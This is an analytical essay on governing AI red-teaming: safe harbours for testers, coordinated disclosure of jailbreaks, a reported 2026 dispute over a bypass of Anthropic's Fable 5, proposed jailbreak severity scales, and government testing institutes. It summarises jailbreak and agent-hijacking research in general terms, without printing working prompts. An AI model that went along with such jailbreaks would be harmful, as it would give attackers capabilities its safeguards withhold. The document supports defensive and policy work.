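The academic argument began with a different worry, that good-faith testers were afraid of the companies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) pointed out that the leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. A usage policy that bans requests for weapons advice applies to a researcher checking the safeguards as well as to a terrorist, and the company can close the researcher's account or sue. Some researchers had already lost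 accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

According to the paper, this uncertainty led researchers to delay projects until someone else had gone first, share findings only with close contacts, or study less dangerous problems because those seemed less likely to get them banned. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so it shows that the fear existed but not how much research it prevented.

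The paper proposed two commitments for developers. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, protects the researchers' accounts from suspension. Both are needed because a tester who is safe from lawsuits can still lose access to the model and be unable to continue working.

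Attackers would like to claim this protection too. Longpre and his co-authors suggested that companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts deserve it, or could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. *Frontier AI Auditing* would limit the protection to testers who disclose responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information, and can show afterwards that they did so. Companies could offer all of this by contract before any legislature acts.

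More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour that same month, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The proposal was modelled on ordinary computer security, where the US Department of Justice had said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The department's definition of good faith requires testers to avoid harm and to use the information primarily for security or safety. It does not depend on who employs them, so a competitor's researchers could in principle qualify, but probably not if their company used the findings mainly to win customers.

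### Passing a flaw to every affected developer

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group of co-authors moved on from protecting testers to organising what happens to their findings. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) makes three proposals. Testers would file standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules while testing. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover dangerous behaviour as well as conventional security bugs, and that include a safe harbour. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

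The reason for the last proposal is that one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Developers train their models on overlapping text from the web and use similar methods to teach them to refuse, so the models can have similar weaknesses. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used freely downloadable models to search automatically for text that would stop a model from refusing, then tried that text on commercial chatbots whose internals they could not see. The attacks often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. A finding about one product is therefore a reason to check the others, but it does not show that they are vulnerable. Classifiers probably make shared weaknesses less common, since each company trains its own.

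A flaw in a model also affects companies that build products on it. If a tester tells only the developer, those companies and the developer's competitors may never hear about the flaw. Developers have little commercial reason to help rivals fix their products, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre and others) found little evidence that they share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

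*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could work. Reports would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta might subscribe to reports tagged with one of its Llama models, and a government agency to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity. The agency would then see a serious finding automatically, and the reporter wouldn't have to choose between telling the developer and telling the state.

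*FLARE-AI* tries to turn these ideas into a working system, starting with a survey of 12 existing channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The longest form had 53 fields, and OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven. Only three channels accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the paper did not know that the relevant channels existed, which is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media. Most forms also failed to collect details that developers need to fix a problem, such as the exact model version and whether the tester reached it through a website or another company's product.

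The system asks three yes-or-no questions at the start:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form stops the submission and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise the form continues with up to 30 fields, only six of them required. It then produces a machine-readable report in a standard format. The reporter can keep the report private or send it at once to any of several dozen developers, security agencies and incident databases.

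The authors consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers also tried early versions of the form by filing flaws they had already found. This tested whether people could use the form, but not whether developers fix flaws faster, which the authors leave to future work. They also acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves, so the system stores no reports by default.

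### Project Zero as a precedent

For more than a decade, software companies have dealt with a competitor that tests their products. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team of security researchers who look for unknown flaws in widely used software, including Microsoft's Windows, Apple's iOS and Google's own products. The team privately sends the vendor a full technical report, then publishes the details after 90 days whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw.

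Project Zero has softened its rules. Since 2015, a vendor that expects to finish slightly late can get up to 14 extra days. Since 2021, if the vendor repairs the flaw within the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users have time to install the update. The deadline falls to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces, within a week of each report, which vendor and product the report concerns and when the deadline expires. The announcement contains no technical details. It is meant to alert other companies that build on the affected software and will need to pass on the repair. The AI coordination centre would alert such companies in much the same way.

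Ryan Schoen's 2022 review of Google Project Zero's record covers 376 flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021 under its 90-day deadline. Vendors had fixed about 93% of them. Nearly half of the flaws were in Microsoft and Apple products, and 60 were in Google's own. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Google compiled these figures itself, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons too, but the figures are good evidence that a rival's reports can be useful and that vendors can work to a deadline someone else sets.

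The vendors did complain. In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled repair, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, said the decision felt like a "gotcha" and that customers might suffer for it. In 2019 Apple objected to a Project Zero article about websites that had been hacking iPhones. Apple had already repaired the flaws, but it said the attack had been narrow and accused Google of giving a false impression of mass exploitation. As with Fable 5, the two companies agreed that the flaws were real but disagreed about how serious they were.

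Project Zero kept much of its credibility because its rules were public, applied to Google too, and left little room to time disclosures to suit itself. No comparable rules governed Amazon's report. An AI company testing its rivals on the same terms could publish its disclosure deadlines in advance and report on its own models too.

The 90-day period itself would not suit AI models well. A company that runs its model on its own servers can update the safeguards for all users at once, so it should need less time than a software vendor whose customers must install a patch. Anthropic had a new classifier in about two weeks. But a jailbreak is harder to fix completely. A patch usually closes a particular hole in a program, whereas a new classifier may miss a reworded version of the same request and will block some harmless requests. A developer that has released its model's weights for anyone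 to download cannot recall the copies.

### What companies let outsiders test

Safe harbours have become more common since 2024 but are still the exception. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. About 36% had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that did, 67% contained some kind of safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the policies that covered only conventional security. At most about one in five of the vendors studied therefore had such a clause. Many of these vendors sell applications or data tools, but among the companies that build the underlying models, only 8% had no reporting channel.

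A safe harbour normally protects only the testing that the policy allows, and few policies mention jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found 11 mentions, and in eight of them the vendor had ruled jailbreaking out of scope. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. OpenAI said that some problems with its models could not be fixed directly. Google's first reason makes sense in ordinary security, where the concern is an attacker who harms another user, but not for misuse, because the user is the attacker and the victims are outside the session. Google does have a separate channel for abuse reports, so excluding jailbreaks from its main bounty programme does not mean it refuses to hear about them.

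About 38% of the policies that mentioned AI restricted who could take part in the programmes, often excluding people from certain countries or subject to export controls. Ten vendors ran private programmes for invited researchers only.

Rivals face an additional restriction, because AI companies' terms commonly forbid customers to use a model to build a competing one. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard practice in the industry. That summer the two companies tested each other's models by agreement and published the results. Rival testing is therefore an accepted practice, but it requires the consent of the company being tested, which can withdraw it. Companies have a legitimate reason to be careful, because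 a competitor could make direct use of what it learned. Charnock and colleagues warn that even independent evaluators who work for several developers could inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another.

The bounty programmes running in 2026 paid more attention to jailbreaks. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for jailbreaks that unlock the model's cyber abilities. According to The Decoder, the company was also setting up a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock. *FLARE-AI*'s survey includes programmes at OpenAI and Google, as well as Mozilla's 0DIN, which accepts reports about any company's AI system. 0DIN is the closest to what the academic researchers want, since testers can use it even if the affected developer offers no reward or has no programme.

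Anthropic's draft severity scale, however, could weaken the incentive to report privately. One of its measures is how easily an attacker could obtain a technique, and a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on it. This is a sensible way to estimate immediate danger, but it means the same flaw can be rated less severe because its finder told only the company.

### The developer's chance to reply

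Critics of direct warnings object that the developer may learn of the government's decision before it can answer the evidence. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source says the government told Amodei and his colleagues that export controls were coming before they had explained why the bypass was relatively simple. Officials say they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate before they acted.

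Supporters of direct warnings can answer that the reporter does not decide how the government responds. A reporter can warn both the government and the developer, as Amazon did. If officials then acted without listening to Anthropic, the fault was in how they handled the report, and silencing the next reporter would not correct it. Supporters can also point out that Project Zero shortens its own deadline to a week when attackers are already using a flaw. A developer guaranteed a period of exclusive notice could spend it persuading itself that nothing was wrong.

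This is a good defence of the right to send the report, but a less convincing defence of the direct route in practice, because the outcome then depends on a government procedure that barely existed in June. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes Adam Gleave, head of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, as saying that "things feel very ad hoc". Officials also appeared to be weighing more than the finding. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* cites a source who told Axios that the escalation may have had less to do with the security risk than with Anthropic's relationship with the government, and that officials were annoyed by the company's "lack of seriousness". According to Reuters, The Information quoted a US official who thought the administration unlikely to impose similar restrictions on other AI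 firms, although Jassy's warning had extended to all frontier models.

A vendor that hears from Project Zero has the complete technical report and knows the deadline from the first day. Anthropic, by its own account, got only verbal evidence from the government and 90 minutes to withdraw the model. A government could accept warnings from anyone and still give the developer the finding in writing, with a few days to reproduce it and respond, unless attackers were already using the technique. This would answer most of the objection without requiring the reporter to wait.

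Anthropic has since moved closer to the officials' position. The Decoder reports that the company promised to share jailbreaks and patterns of misuse with the government quickly after discovering them. If it does, a tester who tells only Anthropic will also be informing the government, but the tester can't check whether the company passed on the report or how it described it.

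## The case for developers grading findings on a shared severity scale

A government that learns of a jailbreak has to decide how serious it is. In June the US government and Anthropic disagreed about the severity of Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, although both accepted that it worked. Anthropic expects more such disputes because it thinks probably no developer can make a jailbreak-proof model. It wants companies and governments to grade jailbreaks on a common scale, as security teams already do for ordinary software flaws. Anthropic announced the plan on June 30 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing companies as partners, and invited more model providers to join. In July it published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

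### Why a yes-or-no test is not enough

Anthropic's premise has some theoretical support. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article by a security practitioner, describes a proof published in June by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST. Vassilev extended Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal systems in mathematics, to AI guardrails and concluded that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The intuition is that people can phrase the same request in endless ways, and a finite set of rules cannot cover them all.

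The proof implies that a bypass always exists, but the time an attacker needs to find one varies enormously. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those two above $14,200. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

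In June, officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, a standard under which they could never approve a release. Once they accept that some jailbreaks will remain, they have to decide which ones to tolerate. Developers similarly have to decide which reports to deal with first.

Counting jailbreaks doesn't settle either question. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that this was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. The argument suits a company whose model did badly, but it has some merit. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, a definition that doesn't account for how much an attacker gains from it.

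### How the scale works

The CJS scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are only informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones, with low, medium and high severity in between. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available, including other AI models. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if an expert has to pick out the few outputs that work.
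- Breadth: how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, while one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. It gets full marks if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

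Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in prompting AI models. A jailbreak might be easy for anyone to use and still produce only what a beginner could find in a textbook.

The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, graders may raise the provisional level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output that is dangerous by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; a weakness that will take a long time to repair; and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another open finding.

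Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) describes Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is rated CJS-0 if it comes from standard tutorials.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk. If one more point on any axis makes a jailbreak three times as dangerous, two more points make it nine times as dangerous, and the total works like a logarithm of the risk. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". The rule about zero gain also fits, because a jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing new adds no risk, however many points it scores on the other axes.

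But this only works if a point means about the same on every axis, and there is little data on real attacks to check that against. A jailbreak that gives a small gain but is broad, easy and public can get a higher total than one that gives expert-level help but is narrow, difficult and secret. A government worried about foreign intelligence services would probably fear the expert-level help more. AI Frontiers similarly argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when aimed at high-risk domains. Graders can raise the rating of such a finding at their discretion, but the formula was supposed to make their judgement less important.

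### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used free logging tool Log4j. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021, when about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable to it. Attackers could use it to steal data or install ransomware. Apache, which maintains the tool, released a patch in December.

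Suppose someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then, so the jailbreak would have given an attacker a large capability gain and would get a correspondingly high CJS level. If the same jailbreak produced the same output on a present-day model, the finding would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

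Log4Shell is still dangerous despite its CJS-0 rating. It has the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied* gives Log4Shell's EPSS score on February 11, 2024 as about 0.98, higher than the scores of nearly all other published flaws. A company with an unpatched server should therefore worry a lot about Log4Shell, even though jailbreaking an AI model to find it would not help an attacker.

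A CJS grade therefore needs a date, since a jailbreak graded CJS-3 in March might be CJS-1 by September if several other models have caught up. This gives a developer some reason to delay grading. The rule against lowering a level does not remove that incentive, because it limits only the grader's discretion, and a later assessment can still use better tools as its baseline.

### Grading the Amazon finding

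Most of the public facts about Amazon's bypass support a low grade on some axes and a higher one on others.

| Axis | Reason for a low score | Reason for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration | Amazon used only known or planted flaws, so the test did not show what else the bypass could unlock |
| Breadth | The outputs all came from one kind of work, reviewing code | The technique worked on several flaws, and in one case the model also produced exploit code |
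| Ease of weaponisation | The researchers needed several manual steps to get their test scripts | The prompt itself reportedly needed no special skill |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported the technique privately | Its researchers found it within two days, and the press later described it |

Discoverability is hard to score. Amazon's bypass seems to have been both confidential, which would give it a 0, and very easy to find, which would give it full marks. If it was as simple as Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* suggests, keeping it confidential gave little protection, because someone else would soon have tried the same thing.

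If the capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. If the gain is one point or more, the other axes count, and the prompt's simplicity could raise the finding by one or more levels. A critic should therefore focus on Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same things.

The claim has outside support. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, said the flagged findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Stamos had also led the open letter against the suspension. Techzine, which was otherwise sceptical of Anthropic, agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most but acknowledged that it knew very little about the details. An official could still reply that the score should reflect the most a determined attacker could gain from the bypass,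 which Amazon's test did not measure.

CVSS handles missing information more cautiously. The scale is maintained by FIRST, an international body of security response teams. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* assumes the highest severity for current threats and for the user's own circumstances when those details are missing. A similar rule for jailbreaks would keep the capability gain rating above zero until somebody had tested the technique on hard problems. It would also produce more false alarms, and after the June suspension Anthropic and its customers know how damaging those can be.

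In its list of forbidden uses, Anthropic makes the danger of finding a flaw depend on whether other models can find it too, but it classes exploit development as high-risk regardless. It nevertheless described Amazon's finding, which included an exploit demonstration, as routine defensive work. The two positions are consistent if the demonstration only tested a patch. Even so, this means a developer can class an output as something it intends to block and then grade the jailbreak that produced it as having no severity.

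### What happened with CVSS

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a precedent. Security teams have used it for nearly two decades to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and it gave vendors, customers and regulators a common vocabulary. But its record is mixed, even on whether two people give the same flaw the same score.

Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people who use CVSS for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024). The respondents scored several metrics inconsistently, even for very common types of vulnerability. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% changed their severity ratings for vulnerabilities they had scored in the main survey. Most knew that CVSS had problems but still considered it useful.

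CJS graders will probably disagree more than CVSS graders do. Many CVSS questions are about a program that anyone can inspect, such as whether an attacker needs an account to exploit the flaw. A CJS grader has to compare a jailbreak with every tool an attacker might have and estimate how much it would help an expert. There are also far fewer past jailbreaks to learn from. In a sensible trial, several developers, a government institute and some independent researchers would grade the same jailbreaks and compare their grades before any government used the scale to make decisions.

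Organisations also relied on CVSS for decisions it could not support. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone works about as well as picking them at random. The score describes how bad a flaw would be in principle, but companies also need to know whether attackers are using it and whether it affects an important system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has now replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision framework called SSVC, which considers these factors.

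The same may happen with jailbreaks. *Resilient Cyber* points out that the same technique could be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a serious threat in an AI agent that controls a company's production systems. None of the four CJS axes covers what the jailbroken model is connected to. This omission matters less when an attacker uses a public model as a tool, which is the danger that worried officials in June, because the attacker supplies the connections.

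CVSS separates base metrics, which describe properties of a flaw that stay constant over time, from threat metrics, which record how the danger develops. CJS combines both in one number. A version of CJS modelled more closely on CVSS might publish a fixed score for what the jailbreak gets the model to do and a dated score for how far this exceeds what other tools offer. Log4Shell would then keep its high fixed score, and readers could see why its dated score had fallen.

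### Developers who grade their own products

The most obvious objection is that developers have a strong interest in giving low grades. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the published criteria make a dishonest grade easier to challenge. In June there were no agreed criteria, and part of the argument became personal. Anthropic had consulted an outside researcher, whom the administration dismissed as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. With a shared scale, officials could instead have named the axis they disputed and given their own score.

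The rule that judgement can only raise a level gives limited protection against bias, because it applies only after the developer has scored the four axes, and most of the opportunity for bias is in that scoring. A developer could minimise a finding without breaking the rule by arguing that the capability gain was zero.

It would help more if the person who reported the jailbreak also graded it, and if both sides had to publish their reasons when their grades differed. A government institute could repeat the comparison with other models. The graders would need the prompts, the outputs, the list of models and the settings used. In June Anthropic named the models that had matched Fable 5, but did not say whether they had done so when asked directly or only after being jailbroken.

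How easily Kimi K2.7 finds the flaws affects the grade. If it finds them when any user asks, an attacker has little reason to bother with Fable 5. If an expert must first spend several days getting past Kimi K2.7's safeguards, Fable 5's bypass could still save the attacker a lot of work.

### A baseline that keeps rising

There is a good reason to measure jailbreaks against current tools, and it predates the dispute over Fable 5. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, observed in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* that today's advanced capability may later become ordinary defensive practice. Once attackers can get a kind of help anywhere, blocking it in one product does little to stop them and prevents defenders from using it.

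Small increases in capability can still add up. Suppose five models come out over two years, each slightly better at hacking than the one before. A jailbreak of each new model gives attackers only a little more than they already had, so every jailbreak gets a low score. By the end, attackers may be able to do things that would have caused an emergency at the start, even though no jailbreak was graded as severe.

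Supporters of CJS can answer that the scale is meant to show how urgently a developer should fix one bypass, and that capability tests before release are meant to show whether models as a group are becoming too dangerous. This answer is fair if governments consider both measures, but less satisfactory if a company uses a low CJS grade to argue that its model is safe to sell.

The weakest safeguards in the industry could also set the baseline for everyone. Anthropic counts publicly deployed models among the tools an attacker already has. If anyone can find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58, attackers effectively have all of its capabilities. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocked only those same capabilities would then provide no capability gain, so one company's poor safeguards would lower the severity rating of its competitors' failures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*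 argues that the security of the whole ecosystem depends heavily on its weakest frontier models.

A jailbreak that worked on every leading model would be the worst case, since each developer could truthfully say that attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The older scoring system in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* avoids this result. Its score, from 0 to 10, rises with the number of models and vendors a technique affects, the range of subjects it covers, and the danger of its outputs. CJS measures breadth by tasks and targets, so it doesn't account for how many models or vendors are affected.

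Graders could leave out any help that attackers can get only by jailbreaking another product. This would stop companies from benefiting from one another's failures, but it would exaggerate how much a new jailbreak helps an attacker who is willing to try other products. Graders could also combine the moving scale with a fixed minimum. FAR.AI has published a standard that lists attacks a frontier model should withstand, based on publicly documented techniques that other developers already defend against. A model fails if those attacks succeed, even if many other models fail too.

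### Rivals as authors, and the Forum's version

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell their own AI models, so they are helping to decide when a flaw in a competitor's product counts as serious. Techzine saw the draft as Anthropic's attempt to write rules for the whole industry. The partners' interests may partly cancel out, though. Amazon, for example, wants its researchers' findings taken seriously but also wants the models it hosts to stay online.

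Rivalry between developers is a better check on individual grades than on the scale itself. Companies have a reason to be strict when they grade a jailbreak of a rival's model. But if they write the scale together, they share an interest in making it lenient, because each expects its own models to be jailbroken eventually. Antitrust law may also limit what rivals can agree on.

Resilient Cyber would prefer an existing security organisation to maintain the scale, ideally OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP has been developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the author acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are represented in it, as are NIST, the NSA and MIT. Moving the scale to OWASP would therefore give people outside the companies a say without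 excluding the companies.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Frontier Model Forum has released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. *Tom's Hardware* found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's earlier draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. Kumari's *Explained* describes the framework as an attempt to establish a common method across developers.

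The Forum keeps the four axes under slightly different names and scores each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure how severe a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely it is to become a problem. By the account in Tom's Hardware, the changes answer some of the objections to CJS:

- Capability gain sets an upper limit on the rating as well as a lower one. A public but nearly useless jailbreak should no longer be able to outrank a secret one that gives expert-level help.
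- Discovery scores 0 if finding the technique takes a great deal of computing, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. If confidentiality no longer lowers the score, researchers who report privately won't make their own findings look less serious.
- A top score for scope requires the same technique to work, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. This gives graders a clearer test than asking how universal a jailbreak is.
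- A capability gain of 0 does not mean that a jailbreak is harmless or that a developer should ignore it. The developer is supposed to deal with it through its usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

The baseline still changes, and the Forum has made capability gain slightly harder to interpret by defining scores of 0 and 3 with different comparisons. A 0 means the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, while a 3 means the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. A jailbreak that completely removed a mediocre model's safeguards could fit both definitions.

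The Forum's members still include the companies whose products the framework would grade. It is also unclear whether the US government will use anything similar. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House discussed a framework for evaluating the cyber risks of frontier models with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. The columnist thinks there may be little to hide yet, and that some secrecy is useful where the government learns about offensive capabilities. But if officials grade jailbreaks by private criteria, a developer could follow the industry's scale and still not know which findings would lead to another suspension.

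## The case for testing by government institutes

Even with a shared severity scale, a developer can be the first to grade its own product. Supporters of government testing would leave that judgement to public institutes such as CAISI in the United States and UK AISI. These institutes sell no models, can use secret information about weapons and attackers, and report to the officials who would have to act on a finding. Developers also give them access to models with the safeguards turned off. But both institutes depend on the companies' goodwill, and their governments have interests of their own.

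### What a public institute can offer

The financial argument for government testing is that a public institute keeps its budget whether a model passes or fails. Other testers can have a financial interest in the result. A security firm that tests for a developer may want to be hired again, and Amazon both profits from Claude and competes with it.

Governments also know things that they cannot share with a company. To judge whether an answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and much of that is classified. In 2025 Anthropic described working around this with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads. The agency tested Claude and gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying nuclear questions from ordinary ones. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and reported 96% accuracy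 in early testing. The work drew on the agency's classified knowledge and Anthropic's model, so neither could easily have done it alone.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, said in May 2026 that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A private evaluator could run the same tests if the developer agreed, but developers have more reason to worry about what happens to such a model outside a secure government facility.

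In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI at first thought its other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI's staff combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. The flaws put users at risk and did not involve users misusing the model, but the same people test for both.

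The last advantage is regular access to the officials in charge. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached the Treasury Secretary almost by accident. An institute inside the Commerce Department already has that access, and it can send the developer the same technical report it sends to officials.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

In the US, NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, these agreements did not require anyone to publish the results and did not include the other frontier companies.

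CAISI signed up Google, Microsoft and xAI for testing on May 5, 2026, about a month after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed banks and governments. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had wanted rapid innovation without guardrails. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to Gold in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, but it has published only a handful.

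Under these agreements, a developer gives CAISI access to a model before release, and CAISI's staff measure the model's capabilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. They can bring in specialists from elsewhere in government through the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the Commerce Department set up in November 2024. Its founding members included the Defense Department, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. NIST says the agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to change. Testing can continue after release.

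None of this obliges a developer to take part or to delay a launch. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, adds that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, an odd role for a body supposed to judge the industry. She accepts that its security tests may be rigorous, but argues that they are not independent of the companies' influence. Voluntary access probably gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with developers, but it gives them no financial interest in the result, and the ChatGPT Agent case suggests they do report unwelcome findings.

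### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, is Executive Order 14409. Its full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a second testing route, in consultation with other agencies. It works as follows:

- The agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting other officials.
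- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is above the threshold.
- If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

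Under the order, the 30 days end when the first trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public release that news reports often give as the endpoint. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a company could offer a week and still follow the order.

The order covers only cyber abilities, and CAISI's agreements remain the main route for testing related to biological and chemical weapons. The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives NIST's director only a consulting role on behalf of the Commerce Department. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the White House also issued a directive restricting CAISI in the week that Anthropic released Fable 5. Influence over AI testing was therefore shifting from the civilian institute to the security agencies.

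The order also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with help from the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. Companies can join voluntarily. To help repair software that AI models might attack, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, checks that reported flaws are real, and decides which patches should come first. The order does not mention reports of jailbreaks, so a finding like Amazon's would have no obvious place there. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the next year's budget.

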